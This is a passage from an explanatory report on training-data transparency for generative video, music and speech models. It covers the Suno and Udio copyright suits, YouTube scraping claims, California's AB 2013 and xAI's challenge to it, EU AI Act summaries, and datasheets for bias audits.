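Anyone can download a public dataset, whereas a leak depends on an employee willing to take a risk. In September 2025, The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation of YouTube videos in AI training datasets, with a tool for searching them. As quoted in Briefly's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies*, Reisner found more than 15.8 million videos from over 2 million channels in at least 13 datasets. Technology companies, universities and research organisations had distributed these datasets through sites such as Hugging Face.

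The people who compile such datasets usually remove titles and creators' names. Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) explains that Reisner extracted the identifier that remained for each video and looked it up on YouTube. This is very reliable because each identifier belongs to only one video.

Reisner relied on research papers and conversations with AI developers to connect datasets to companies. No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI* quotes the resulting list: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Runway, ByteDance, Snap and Tencent. If a company's researchers say in a paper that they trained on a dataset, that is strong evidence that the company used it for something.

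The evidence usually fails to connect the datasets used in research to the products companies sell. beSpacific's *Hundreds of thousands of videos from news publishers* reproduces a Nieman Lab summary, which reports that companies used the videos for research or, in some cases, to build products. A company might use a public dataset for a paper and a private one for the model it sells. It might also leave out some of the videos, as The Atlantic warns users of its search tool in a note reprinted in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025).

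Suppose a film-maker finds one of her videos in a dataset that a company's researchers used. If there is a 50% chance that the product team used the same dataset, and filters kept 30% of its videos, the chance that her video helped train the product is

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

If she finds 20 of her videos there, and the filters treated each one independently, the chance that at least one was used is

0.5 × (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 0.50

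Finding more of her videos makes the filtering nearly irrelevant, but it cannot raise the probability above 50%, because she still does not know whether the product team used the dataset. She would learn even less from not finding her videos, since companies also have collections they have never shared.

### What Suno and Udio have admitted

A lawsuit can fill this gap by forcing a developer to answer questions and hand over records. Readers of the resulting papers need to distinguish allegations, which one side claims, from admissions, which a party concedes, and rulings, which a judge makes. Even a ruling may establish no facts about the training data. An American judge who refuses to dismiss a suit at the start has assumed that the factual allegations are true and decided only that they could support a legal claim.

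The three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. In its answer that August, Suno (2024) said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet and had respected paywalls and password protections. Udio also acknowledged training on copyrighted recordings. Both companies pleaded fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The record industry's trade association called the admissions a "major concession", according to Music Business Worldwide's *As Suno and Udio admit training AI with unlicensed music*.

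Suno's statement was sweeping, but it named no website, artist or recording. The company also rejected the labels' attempt to identify recordings from outputs. The labels had entered the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and got a song with the original's rhythm and melodic shape. Suno replied that Spotify has hundreds of versions of the song, so the match did not identify Universal's recording as the source. That is a sound objection to this piece of evidence, but Suno also wrote that the case was not a "whodunnit", because its data probably included many Universal recordings. It said the labels could look for them once discovery began, the stage before trial in which each side has to give the other its relevant evidence.

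Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. Suno did not formally admit using yt-dlp to obtain training audio from the site until September 1, 2026 (Suno, 2026). Udio had made a similar admission in April. Neither company concedes that it broke the law, and Suno still denies that similarities between its outputs and the labels' songs "betray" what it trained on.

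The admission matters because the labels now also accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's "rolling cipher", a scrambled code that a program has to solve before it can download a file. American law bans bypassing controls on access to copyrighted works. Suno argues that the cipher controls copying, not access, and that the labels added the claim to evade the fair use defence. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed the labels to bring the claim. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that another judge, Alvin Hellerstein, let a similar claim against Udio proceed in April. Neither judge has decided whether the companies broke this law. But the claims make how the companies downloaded files legally relevant, so lawyers can now ask for evidence about it that no audit of outputs could provide.

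The Munich court is the only one that has ruled against Suno on the merits, and it found that the company had bypassed a protection on YouTube. Its July 2026 judgment, in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, covers six compositions but not their recordings, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). According to CMS, Suno argued that the model contains only mathematical patterns and that the outputs depended mainly on GEMA's prompts.

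### How discovery multiplied the list of recordings

The American cases show how much more a plaintiff can find with access to the training data. The labels say they named only 560 recordings in their first complaint against Suno because the company would not disclose what it had used. After inspecting its data, they asked to add 61,026 more. Sony did the same with Udio.

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
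| Recordings in the original suit | 560 | 333 remaining |
| Recordings the labels asked to add after inspecting the data | 61,026 | 30,442 |
| Judge's decision | Refused, but suggested a separate suit | Refused |
| Next step | Second suit over 60,202 recordings, September 2026 | Second suit over thousands of recordings, July 2026 |

PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) gives the Suno figures. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* give those for Udio. The longer lists are still allegations, but they are much better evidence than a similar-sounding output because the labels compiled them after seeing the training data.

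The lawsuits also show how large the legal risk of disclosing a file list can be. The labels are seeking up to $150,000 per recording, or $84 million for the original 560. At that rate, the second suit against Suno would add about $9 billion. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to $200 per recording, or about $12 million for the second suit.

By December 2026, no American court had decided whether Suno's training was fair use. In its answer to the second suit, Suno repeated the YouTube admission and again pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause that suit until the judge rules on fair use in the first one. That day, Saylor set June 22, 2027 as the deadline for the motions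 that could decide the first case without a trial, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Suno faces a separate copyright suit, in which Saylor let most of the claims proceed in August, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026).

### The bind for plaintiffs

Discovery produced the evidence the labels needed, but a plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before a judge orders a developer to open its records. To survive that motion, the plaintiff must describe facts that make the claim plausible, and the most useful facts are in those records.

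Three YouTube creators accuse Amazon of scraping millions of videos to train its video model Nova Reel. According to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*, Amazon replied that they had failed to link the model to certain datasets, which made their claims "entirely speculative". This is a reasonable objection to the evidence, since the Nova Reel team did not necessarily use the same datasets as Amazon researchers who published papers. It is a less persuasive reason to end the case, because only Amazon has the records that could settle the question. But if courts required no evidence at all, anyone with a YouTube channel could put any video developer through an expensive inspection.

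Judges have recently let several such cases continue. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that in autumn 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that Runway must face a proposed class action over scraped YouTube videos because the allegations were sufficient at this stage. Plaintiffs had also filed at least two proposed class actions against Runway in California in February: *Gardner v. Runway* (2026) and one described in Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026).

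ByteDance lost a similar motion in California, where the judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Snap and Apple must also face suits over text-to-video training, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). None of these rulings establishes that a company trained a product on the plaintiffs' videos, but they bring the plaintiffs closer to records that could establish it.

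Plaintiffs can therefore sometimes get past this bind, and they have a better chance if they have a leak, a revealing research paper or a famous catalogue. This also gives developers a reason to publish less. If a company names its datasets in a paper, creators can cite the paper to support a complaint that the company could otherwise call guesswork.

Plaintiffs who reach discovery can still run out of time. Judge Hellerstein refused to add the 30,442 recordings to the Udio case, noting that document discovery was almost over and that so many additions would require substantial further work. Sony could not have listed those recordings with confidence until it saw the data, and by then it was too late to add them. A second suit is affordable for a large label but probably not for an independent musician.

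### What protective orders keep from the public

Even when a plaintiff gets access to training data, the public usually does not. Courts issue protective orders that limit who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. Udio's training data was designated "highly confidential – attorneys' eyes only". Music Business Worldwide's *Udio asks court to seal the size of its AI training data* reports that the record labels' representatives had to inspect it in a secure room, on computers without internet access.

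These restrictions sensibly protect recordings and trade secrets during a case. They also mean that other musicians cannot ask the labels' lawyers to look for their songs, and that the lawyers cannot give academics the list of recordings needed to check a membership test on Udio.

In 2026, both music companies also tried to keep the total number of files they had allegedly trained on out of the public record. Suno asked to seal its figure after the news site Inner City Press opposed the secrecy, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno moves to keep size of its AI training data sealed*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files* (2026) describes a further request Suno made in June. Complete Music Update's *Suno really doesn't want you to know how many audio files* notes that lawyers at Universal and Sony already knew the number.

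Udio argued that rivals could use its total to build competing products faster and more cheaply, and to work out parts of its training strategy. xAI makes a related trade-secret argument in its suit against California's disclosure law. Sony replied that rivals could learn nothing from a single total about how Udio built its models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music urges court to reject Udio’s bid*. Sony has the better argument. A rival might learn something from knowing whether Udio used one million files or fifty million, but it would not learn which files Udio chose, how Udio captioned them or how long it trained on them. Suno had already said publicly that it used tens of millions of recordings.

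Udio did not ask to seal the names of the recordings that Sony identified, so the public could see which songs were allegedly in the collection, though not what share of it they made up. Sony's 30,442 recordings would be about 3% of a collection of one million files but about 0.1% of a collection of 30 million.

Hellerstein first granted Udio's request, then vacated that order on June 3 and invited both sides to argue the question, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio’s ‘confidential’ data* (2026). The fair use motions may make more information public, because both sides will have to submit evidence to the judge, and American courts generally give the public a stronger right to see papers a judge relies on than documents lawyers only exchange with each other.

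### Settlements and licences

A settlement can end a case before that happens. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Warner and Udio's joint announcement promised models trained on "licensed and authorized music", according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). BMG, which had not joined the 2024 suit, licensed its catalogue to Suno in August 2026 and settled any claims over Suno's past use of it.

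These agreements give the labels control over future use, and probably money, but reveal little more to the public about the older models. Protective orders normally remain in force after a case ends, so anything Warner's lawyers learned about Suno's data is likely to stay confidential. The financial terms are often secret too. Warner and Suno did not disclose theirs, and Universal and Sony have been trying to obtain the details, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* (2026) predicts that a fair use ruling will change both sides' bargaining power. Either side might therefore prefer to settle before the ruling, which would leave the legal question open and much of the evidence sealed.

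A licence for some of a model's training data does not show where the rest came from. Suno presents its version 6 models as a partnership with the music industry. But *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony allege Suno found a roundabout way to train them on unlicensed music. A developer could, for example, delete a collection of unlicensed recordings and then train a new model on songs that the old one had generated. Without the training records, a customer could not tell whether that had happened.

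### Little evidence about who is in the data

Almost all of this evidence concerns copying, because that is what the lawsuits are about. Auditors of bias need figures that a court doesn't need to decide whether Suno infringed a copyright, such as what share of its recordings are ghazals or how many of the singers are women. The lists that emerge from lawsuits are a poor way to estimate these figures. The 60,202 recordings in the second Suno suit all come from labels owned by Universal or Sony, so they don't show whether Suno trained mainly on major-label music or on something else.

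The leaks contain a few hints about the composition of the training data. According to SiliconANGLE's *In latest AI training drama, Runway accused of using publicly available YouTube*, the Runway spreadsheet called for particular subjects and camera work, and a diverse set of people. Willison quotes an internal Nvidia email about measuring the collected videos against a "desired distribution". Both companies seem to have considered what mix of footage they wanted, and Nvidia apparently measured it. But a request for diverse people does not show what the staff found, and the target distribution might concern camera angles rather than people.

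Public datasets are more useful for this purpose because researchers can count what they contain. Creator Handbook's *Tool reveals how many YouTube videos are used in AI training* reports that Reisner's datasets include nearly 50,000 videos from TED and more than 33,000 from the BBC. Researchers could draw a random sample of the videos still on YouTube and record the languages, countries and apparent sex of the people in them. The sample would describe a dataset that Runway or ByteDance has used for some purpose, but not the mix of footage used to train the models they sell.

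The lawyers who inspected Udio's data could probably have counted the songs in Portuguese, but their clients had no legal reason to pay for the count, and the protective order would probably have prevented its publication.

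## Laws that require disclosure of training data

California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a generative AI model, but do not require a list of the individual works.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 that people in California can use, including free ones. The developer must post documentation of its training data on its website before releasing a system, and again before a substantial change such as retraining. The law exempts systems built solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

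The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least these items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of labels or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
5. whether any of the data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent
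6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of customers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data made by a computer

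A developer could arguably answer five of the twelve items (5 to 8 and 12) with yes or no. The statute does not define "high-level summary", so it is unclear how much detail the other seven need. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance on this by January 2026.

AB 2013 does not state a penalty. Sokhansanj expects the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be negligible for OpenAI if a court counted each inadequate statement as one violation, or enormous if it counted every Californian who used the system. The state seems to be preparing to check compliance. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California's Department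 of Justice asked for money to monitor and enforce the requirement.

The law also creates no central register of statements. Suno publishes its statements on its help pages, and xAI put its own in a document titled "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". An auditor who cannot find a statement from Google, Runway or ElevenLabs therefore cannot easily tell whether the company has failed to publish one or has put it somewhere unexpected.

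### Suno's two statements

Suno has published the *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* for its music and video models and the *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)* for its speech models. The table covers both item by item.

| Item | Music and video models | Speech models | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Users' content and activity, "certain other licensed content", text from language models, public instrument samples | Public audio files from websites | Kinds of source, but no website or licensor |
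| Purpose | To create and edit music, voices and music videos | To create speech and other sounds | Nothing about bias or provenance |
| Number of data points | Over 100 million music files; no figure for video | "Millions" of files | Rough scale only |
| Types of data | Music files with text about genres and types of music | Audio files with text | Suno has genre descriptions, but gives no count for any genre |
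| Copyright | Material that "may be" protected | Material that "may be" protected | No clear answer |
| Bought or licensed | Some content licensed through partnerships | "Publicly-available data", with no licence mentioned | Not what share is licensed |
| Personal information | Users' content and activity | Mostly public material, which Suno says is not personal information | Not whose voices are included |
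| Aggregate consumer information | Generally not knowingly included | Not knowingly included | Very little |
| Cleaning | Removal of "junk or other low-quality data" | The same | A quality filter exists, but not what it removes |
| Collection period | Since 2023, continuing | Since fall 2022 | Start dates only |
| First use | Shortly after collection began in 2023 | Shortly after collection began in spring 2023 | The two start dates for speech conflict |
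| Synthetic data | Used | Not used | Not how much, or which model made it |

The row on types of data is the most frustrating for an auditor of bias. Suno says that the text attached to its music files helps its models learn what particular genres sound like. Suno could presumably search that text for "ghazal" or "soukous" and publish rough counts within a day, but AB 2013 does not require this. The speech statement also lists no languages or accents, so someone who finds that Suno's speech models handle Nigerian English badly cannot check whether the training data included much of it.

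Item 9 makes Suno acknowledge a quality filter, but an auditor would need to know what share of each genre it discarded.

In its statement, Suno describes the volume of available data as consistent with the number of outputs people have generated with its service. This suggests that much of the "user content" is songs that Suno's own models made. A new model trained on these songs could inherit an older model's biases. For example, if the older model produced pop when users asked for ghazals, the new one would have learned from pop songs labelled as ghazals.

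Training on such songs would also fit Universal and Sony's allegation of indirect use of unlicensed music, but the statement does not prove that allegation. Users can also upload their own recordings, and Suno does not disclose how much of the collection is licensed.

Suno's current music statement also differs from its 2024 court answer, which described training on music from across the open internet. The statement mentions publicly available material only for instrument samples. It may cover only Suno's current models, but Suno does not list the versions covered, and it says it began collecting music in 2023, when it was still building its older models. In its speech statement, Suno names the open web as its source and gives the same assurance about respecting paywalls and passwords that it gave the court.

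Suno has edited the page with its music statement, so an earlier version might have listed the open web too. AB 2013 does not require developers to keep old versions online. Auditors should therefore save a dated copy of each statement when they test a system, or they may later compare its outputs with a description of different data.

The law has still led to one somewhat useful disclosure, the public minimum of 100 million music files in Suno's statement. This may not be the same collection whose size Suno asked a court to seal.

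### OpenAI's shared summary

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one document. It lists nearly the same sources as the Sora 2 system card, plus synthetic data. It gives the amount of data in "trillions of tokens", which does not reveal how many hours of video OpenAI used to train Sora. Popular AI reports that OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, years before it released a video model.

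A summary that combines the training data for all of a company's products can be accurate and still nearly useless to an auditor of one product. If 1% of OpenAI's data were video and half of that video came from YouTube, YouTube would supply half of Sora's footage but only 0.5% of the combined data. The summary could then list it under "publicly available data" without naming YouTube.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's short summary with a more structured one from Anthropic and expects many companies to model their own statements on these two. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both as stopping well short of details about particular datasets. Unless California objects, what the largest companies published in the first month will probably set the standard for a "high-level" summary.

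### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025 to block the law. It published a limited disclosure the next day. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to suspend enforcement against the company while the case continued. It made three constitutional arguments.

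xAI's first argument concerns trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has accepted can be property. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and AB 2013 offers none. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are valuable because rivals do not know them, and that publication would destroy that value. As an example, the company describes a developer that trains on court rulings from a less obvious website than its competitors use. If competitors learned the site's name, they could collect the same material.

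This argument is reasonable for a list of sources. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but found that xAI had not shown how the argument applied to its own data. According to PPC Land (2026), the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

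Timing may help xAI's takings claim. Sokhansanj notes that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI began building its models in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and the law applies to systems released as early as 2022. A developer that starts collecting video now would have a weaker claim because it already knows about the disclosure rule.

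xAI's second argument is that California is forcing it to speak. American courts are suspicious of laws that compel particular statements, and xAI wants them to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The company also argues that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour some viewpoints over others. Sokhansanj considers this point weak, because an exemption based on a system's purpose is not obviously a judgement about anyone's opinions.

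Judge Bernal decided that the required summary was probably commercial speech, since it informs people choosing between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. xAI argued that consumers care about how a model performs and have no use for facts about datasets. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them, but also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use.

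Suno's statements show that disclosures can fail to inform consumers. A wedding singer choosing a music service learns almost nothing from "certain other licensed content". The problem is how little the companies have disclosed, and a more specific summary would address it. Journalists could also interpret the data for consumers, as WIRED did with Sora's outputs.

xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague to follow. The company says it cannot tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages", or whether a "dataset" means each collection it downloaded or the public internet as a whole. Bernal noted that a list of required topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI itself used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. The judge left some questions open, including whether the law covers data used only in development and not in training.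 On the length of a summary, at least, xAI has a point. Suno and OpenAI could each multiply their statements by ten and still call them high-level.

On March 4, 2026, Bernal refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Several groups have since supported California. The surveillance watchdog S.T.O.P. compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate product information reach the public. CAIDP, which also supports California, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the law does not require companies to publish their models or source code.

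Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions could take years more to resolve.

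California can most easily defend AB 2013 in court by requiring very little disclosure under it. The state told the appeals court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. Sokhansanj similarly observes that the trade-secret claim becomes much weaker if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's. But auditors need details such as the names of websites and the share of footage from each, and requiring those would make the claim stronger.

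Legislators could avoid some of this conflict by letting companies give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. Sokhansanj points to SB 53, California's safety law for the most advanced models, which allows developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish. For training data, a rule like that would let a state official see whether a video company had used YouTube, but channel owners would still have to rely on the official to act.

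### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's form for this summary has three sections. The first identifies the provider and model and gives the amount and type of data. The second covers the data's sources, and the third covers how the provider processed the data, including how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

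Companies report the amounts in very broad ranges. In the summary that Google completed for Gemma 4, its family of open models, the choices for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, so two companies could tick the same box for collections of very different sizes. The form also uses ranges for images, audio and video.

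The section on sources asks for more:

| Kind of data | What the provider has to state | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones | How much of each the provider kept |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for which media | The licensors, the works and the price |
| Data scraped from websites | Its crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content | The pages, channels and files |
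| Users' data | Whether it used data from the model or its other services | Which users' material it took |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used such data, and information about the models that made it | The individual items |

Small companies have to list only the top 5% of the domains they scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Either version of the list could show whether Sora was trained on YouTube videos, a question OpenAI's executives avoided. If a developer had scraped large amounts of video from YouTube, youtube.com should be near the top of its list. That entry would cover millions of channels, however, so a film-maker who posts there would learn very little about her own films. A blogger with a personal domain might learn more, but a small site is unlikely to be in the top 10% that larger companies must list.

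Google could probably disclose even less about its use of YouTube videos than a rival that scraped them. Because it owns YouTube, it could describe the videos in general terms as data from its other products, without listing a domain. Under the licensing rule, a music company in Suno's position could similarly state that it has licences for audio without naming Warner or revealing how many of Warner's recordings they cover.

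The EU duty to publish a summary of training data took effect on August 2, 2025 for new models. The Commission gained the power to enforce it, including with fines, a year later. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025, so if it was offering the model in the EU by that August, a summary might not appear until most customers have moved to a newer model.

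Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, a much clearer threat than anything in AB 2013.

### Which video, speech and music models the EU rule covers

A provider must supply a summary of its training data only if its model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines use two signs to identify such models: training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. These criteria explicitly include text-to-video models but do not appear to cover models that generate only music.

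The threshold may exclude many speech models too. A common estimate of the computation used to train a model that predicts tokens is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a speech model with 2 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. At 50 tokens per second of sound, those tokens would be more than 5 million hours of speech. A company could train a very good voice generator on less than this and would not have to publish a summary of its training data.

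It is unclear whether Suno's models count as general-purpose. Their songs usually contain sung words, so one could argue that they generate language as audio. One could also argue that a model made only for songs is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took. The guidelines treat their two signs only as indications, so the Commission could decide either way. AB 2013 avoids this problem because it covers any generative system that the public can use, whatever its size or purpose.

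### The summaries published so far

Few companies published a summary before they could be fined. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, who developed a 242-metric assessment, had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty began. The delay for older models only partly explains this, since developers released many new models in that time.

Disclosure picked up around the date when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, which seems to have had more effect than the duty to disclose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before the Commission's powers began. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the previous December, and its summary is marked as the first version, so customers apparently waited more than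 seven months for it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on September 2. In it, OpenAI says that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release treated women's voices differently, an auditor comparing the versions could not use the summary to check whether the data had changed.

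Those three summaries and Google's for Gemma 4 cover general-purpose models that mainly produce text. They show how companies fill in the form, but auditors of video systems need a summary for a model such as Veo or Kling. Google describes Gemma 4's text as including web documents from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A similar description of video data, such as "films, sports and online clips", would help an auditor only slightly, because it would still omit the proportion of each type.

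### Bills that would identify individual works

Neither the California law nor the EU rule lets a musician find out whether a developer used a particular song. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

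This would help plaintiffs who now have to sue before they can see the records. The YouTube creators whom Amazon accused of guesswork, for example, could have requested them first. The main risk is the cost to companies, because millions of people own copyrights in songs and videos, and even a small fraction of them could send a company more subpoenas than its lawyers could handle. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

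The California Legislature has considered a more direct route in *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). As introduced that February, the bill would have let copyright owners sue developers who did not give them the required list of their materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, argued against such a duty before a legislative panel in December, pointing to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders. That cooperation benefits news agencies and film studios that can negotiate a contract, but it is of little use to songwriters whom OpenAI has no reason to contact.

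Even if developers do not know whose work is in a collection of 100 million audio files, they could use audio fingerprinting to search it for a musician's track and report any matches. This technique, which phone apps use to identify songs, finds copies of a recording from short patterns in its sound. It would miss covers and heavily altered copies, and it would not work if the developer had deleted the files after training. It would still be far more reliable than a membership test run from outside the company.

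In Britain, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers reveal which copyrighted works they had used, and the House of Commons rejected the proposal each time. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act only required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI, including transparency, within nine months, so the Act itself gives auditors of Suno or Veo no new information.

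### Language, region and demographic make-up

AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose which languages, regions or groups of people are in the data. Item 7 comes closest, because California's definition of personal information includes characteristics such as race and sex, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But developers only have to state whether the datasets include personal information, so a "yes" would not show how many women are in a speech collection.

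Sokhansanj points out that the law does not require any reporting on bias. Yet its legislative history mentions helping to "identify and mitigate biases", and California told the appeals court that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from.

The EU form requires somewhat more, including a general description of the languages in the data and of other relevant characteristics, such as regional or demographic ones. It does not require percentages or set categories, so "mainly English, with many other languages" could be an acceptable answer for a speech model. That would confirm that English dominates, but an auditor investigating poor Yoruba output would not learn whether the model was trained on ten hours of Yoruba or ten thousand. The TRAIN Act and AB 412 concern copyright owners and would not require such figures.

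A legislature could require developers to disclose, within ranges, the share of training hours in each major language. In the United States, this might be fairly safe from a challenge like xAI's, because the number of hours of Hindi in a dataset is a plain fact about a product. Figures on race or gender would be easier to attack, since xAI already argues that California's interest in bias is an attempt to influence what its models express. A law that began with languages and regions would avoid most of that dispute, but auditors would still lack the figures on race they need to explain why the people Veo generates tend to have light skin.

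## Data documentation and independent audits

Developers could use datasheets to publish the figures that the disclosure laws leave out, such as the hours of training speech in each language. A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset's sources, composition, collection, processing and intended use. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, taking the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a similar sheet with each component. The questions are the same for every dataset, so readers notice when a developer skips one. But datasheets are voluntary, and *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers tend to make general claims about their training data that nobody can verify.

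### What a datasheet should record

Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions for datasets of any kind. A datasheet for video, music or speech would need at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source platform | Hours from each website, library or supplier | Whether the surgeons come mostly from television dramas |
| Language | Hours of speech, and separately of singing, in each language | Whether poor Yoruba output goes with a shortage of Yoruba recordings |
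| Region | The place a clip shows or a speaker comes from, not the uploader's address | Whether most of the hospitals are American |
| Genre | Hours in each genre, and who assigned the labels | Whether the collection has many ghazals, or has them filed under pop |
| Speakers and performers | Shares by gender, age, accent and ethnicity, with error rates | Whether a skew in the outputs is already in the recordings |
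| Captioning method | The people or model that wrote the captions, their instructions and a sample | Whether the captions call women in scrubs nurses |
| Permission | The file's own licence, the source's terms and the date of copying | Whether the developer could rely on the licence |
| Discarded material | The same shares before and after filtering | Whether a quality filter removed the rural clinics |

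The transparency index by Wan and colleagues suggests two more fields, one for what the developer paid for licensed data and one for the instructions it gave to the people who produced its data. A voice company that asked the people reading its scripts to speak "neutrally", for example, may have excluded strong accents before recording anything.

Separate totals can also hide gaps. Suppose a speech collection has 10,000 hours of recordings, of which 5,000 are by women and 1,000 are in Nigerian English. The amount of Nigerian English spoken by women could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 hours. An auditor who finds that a service gives Nigerian women British accents would need that number.

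### An audit of public speech and video datasets

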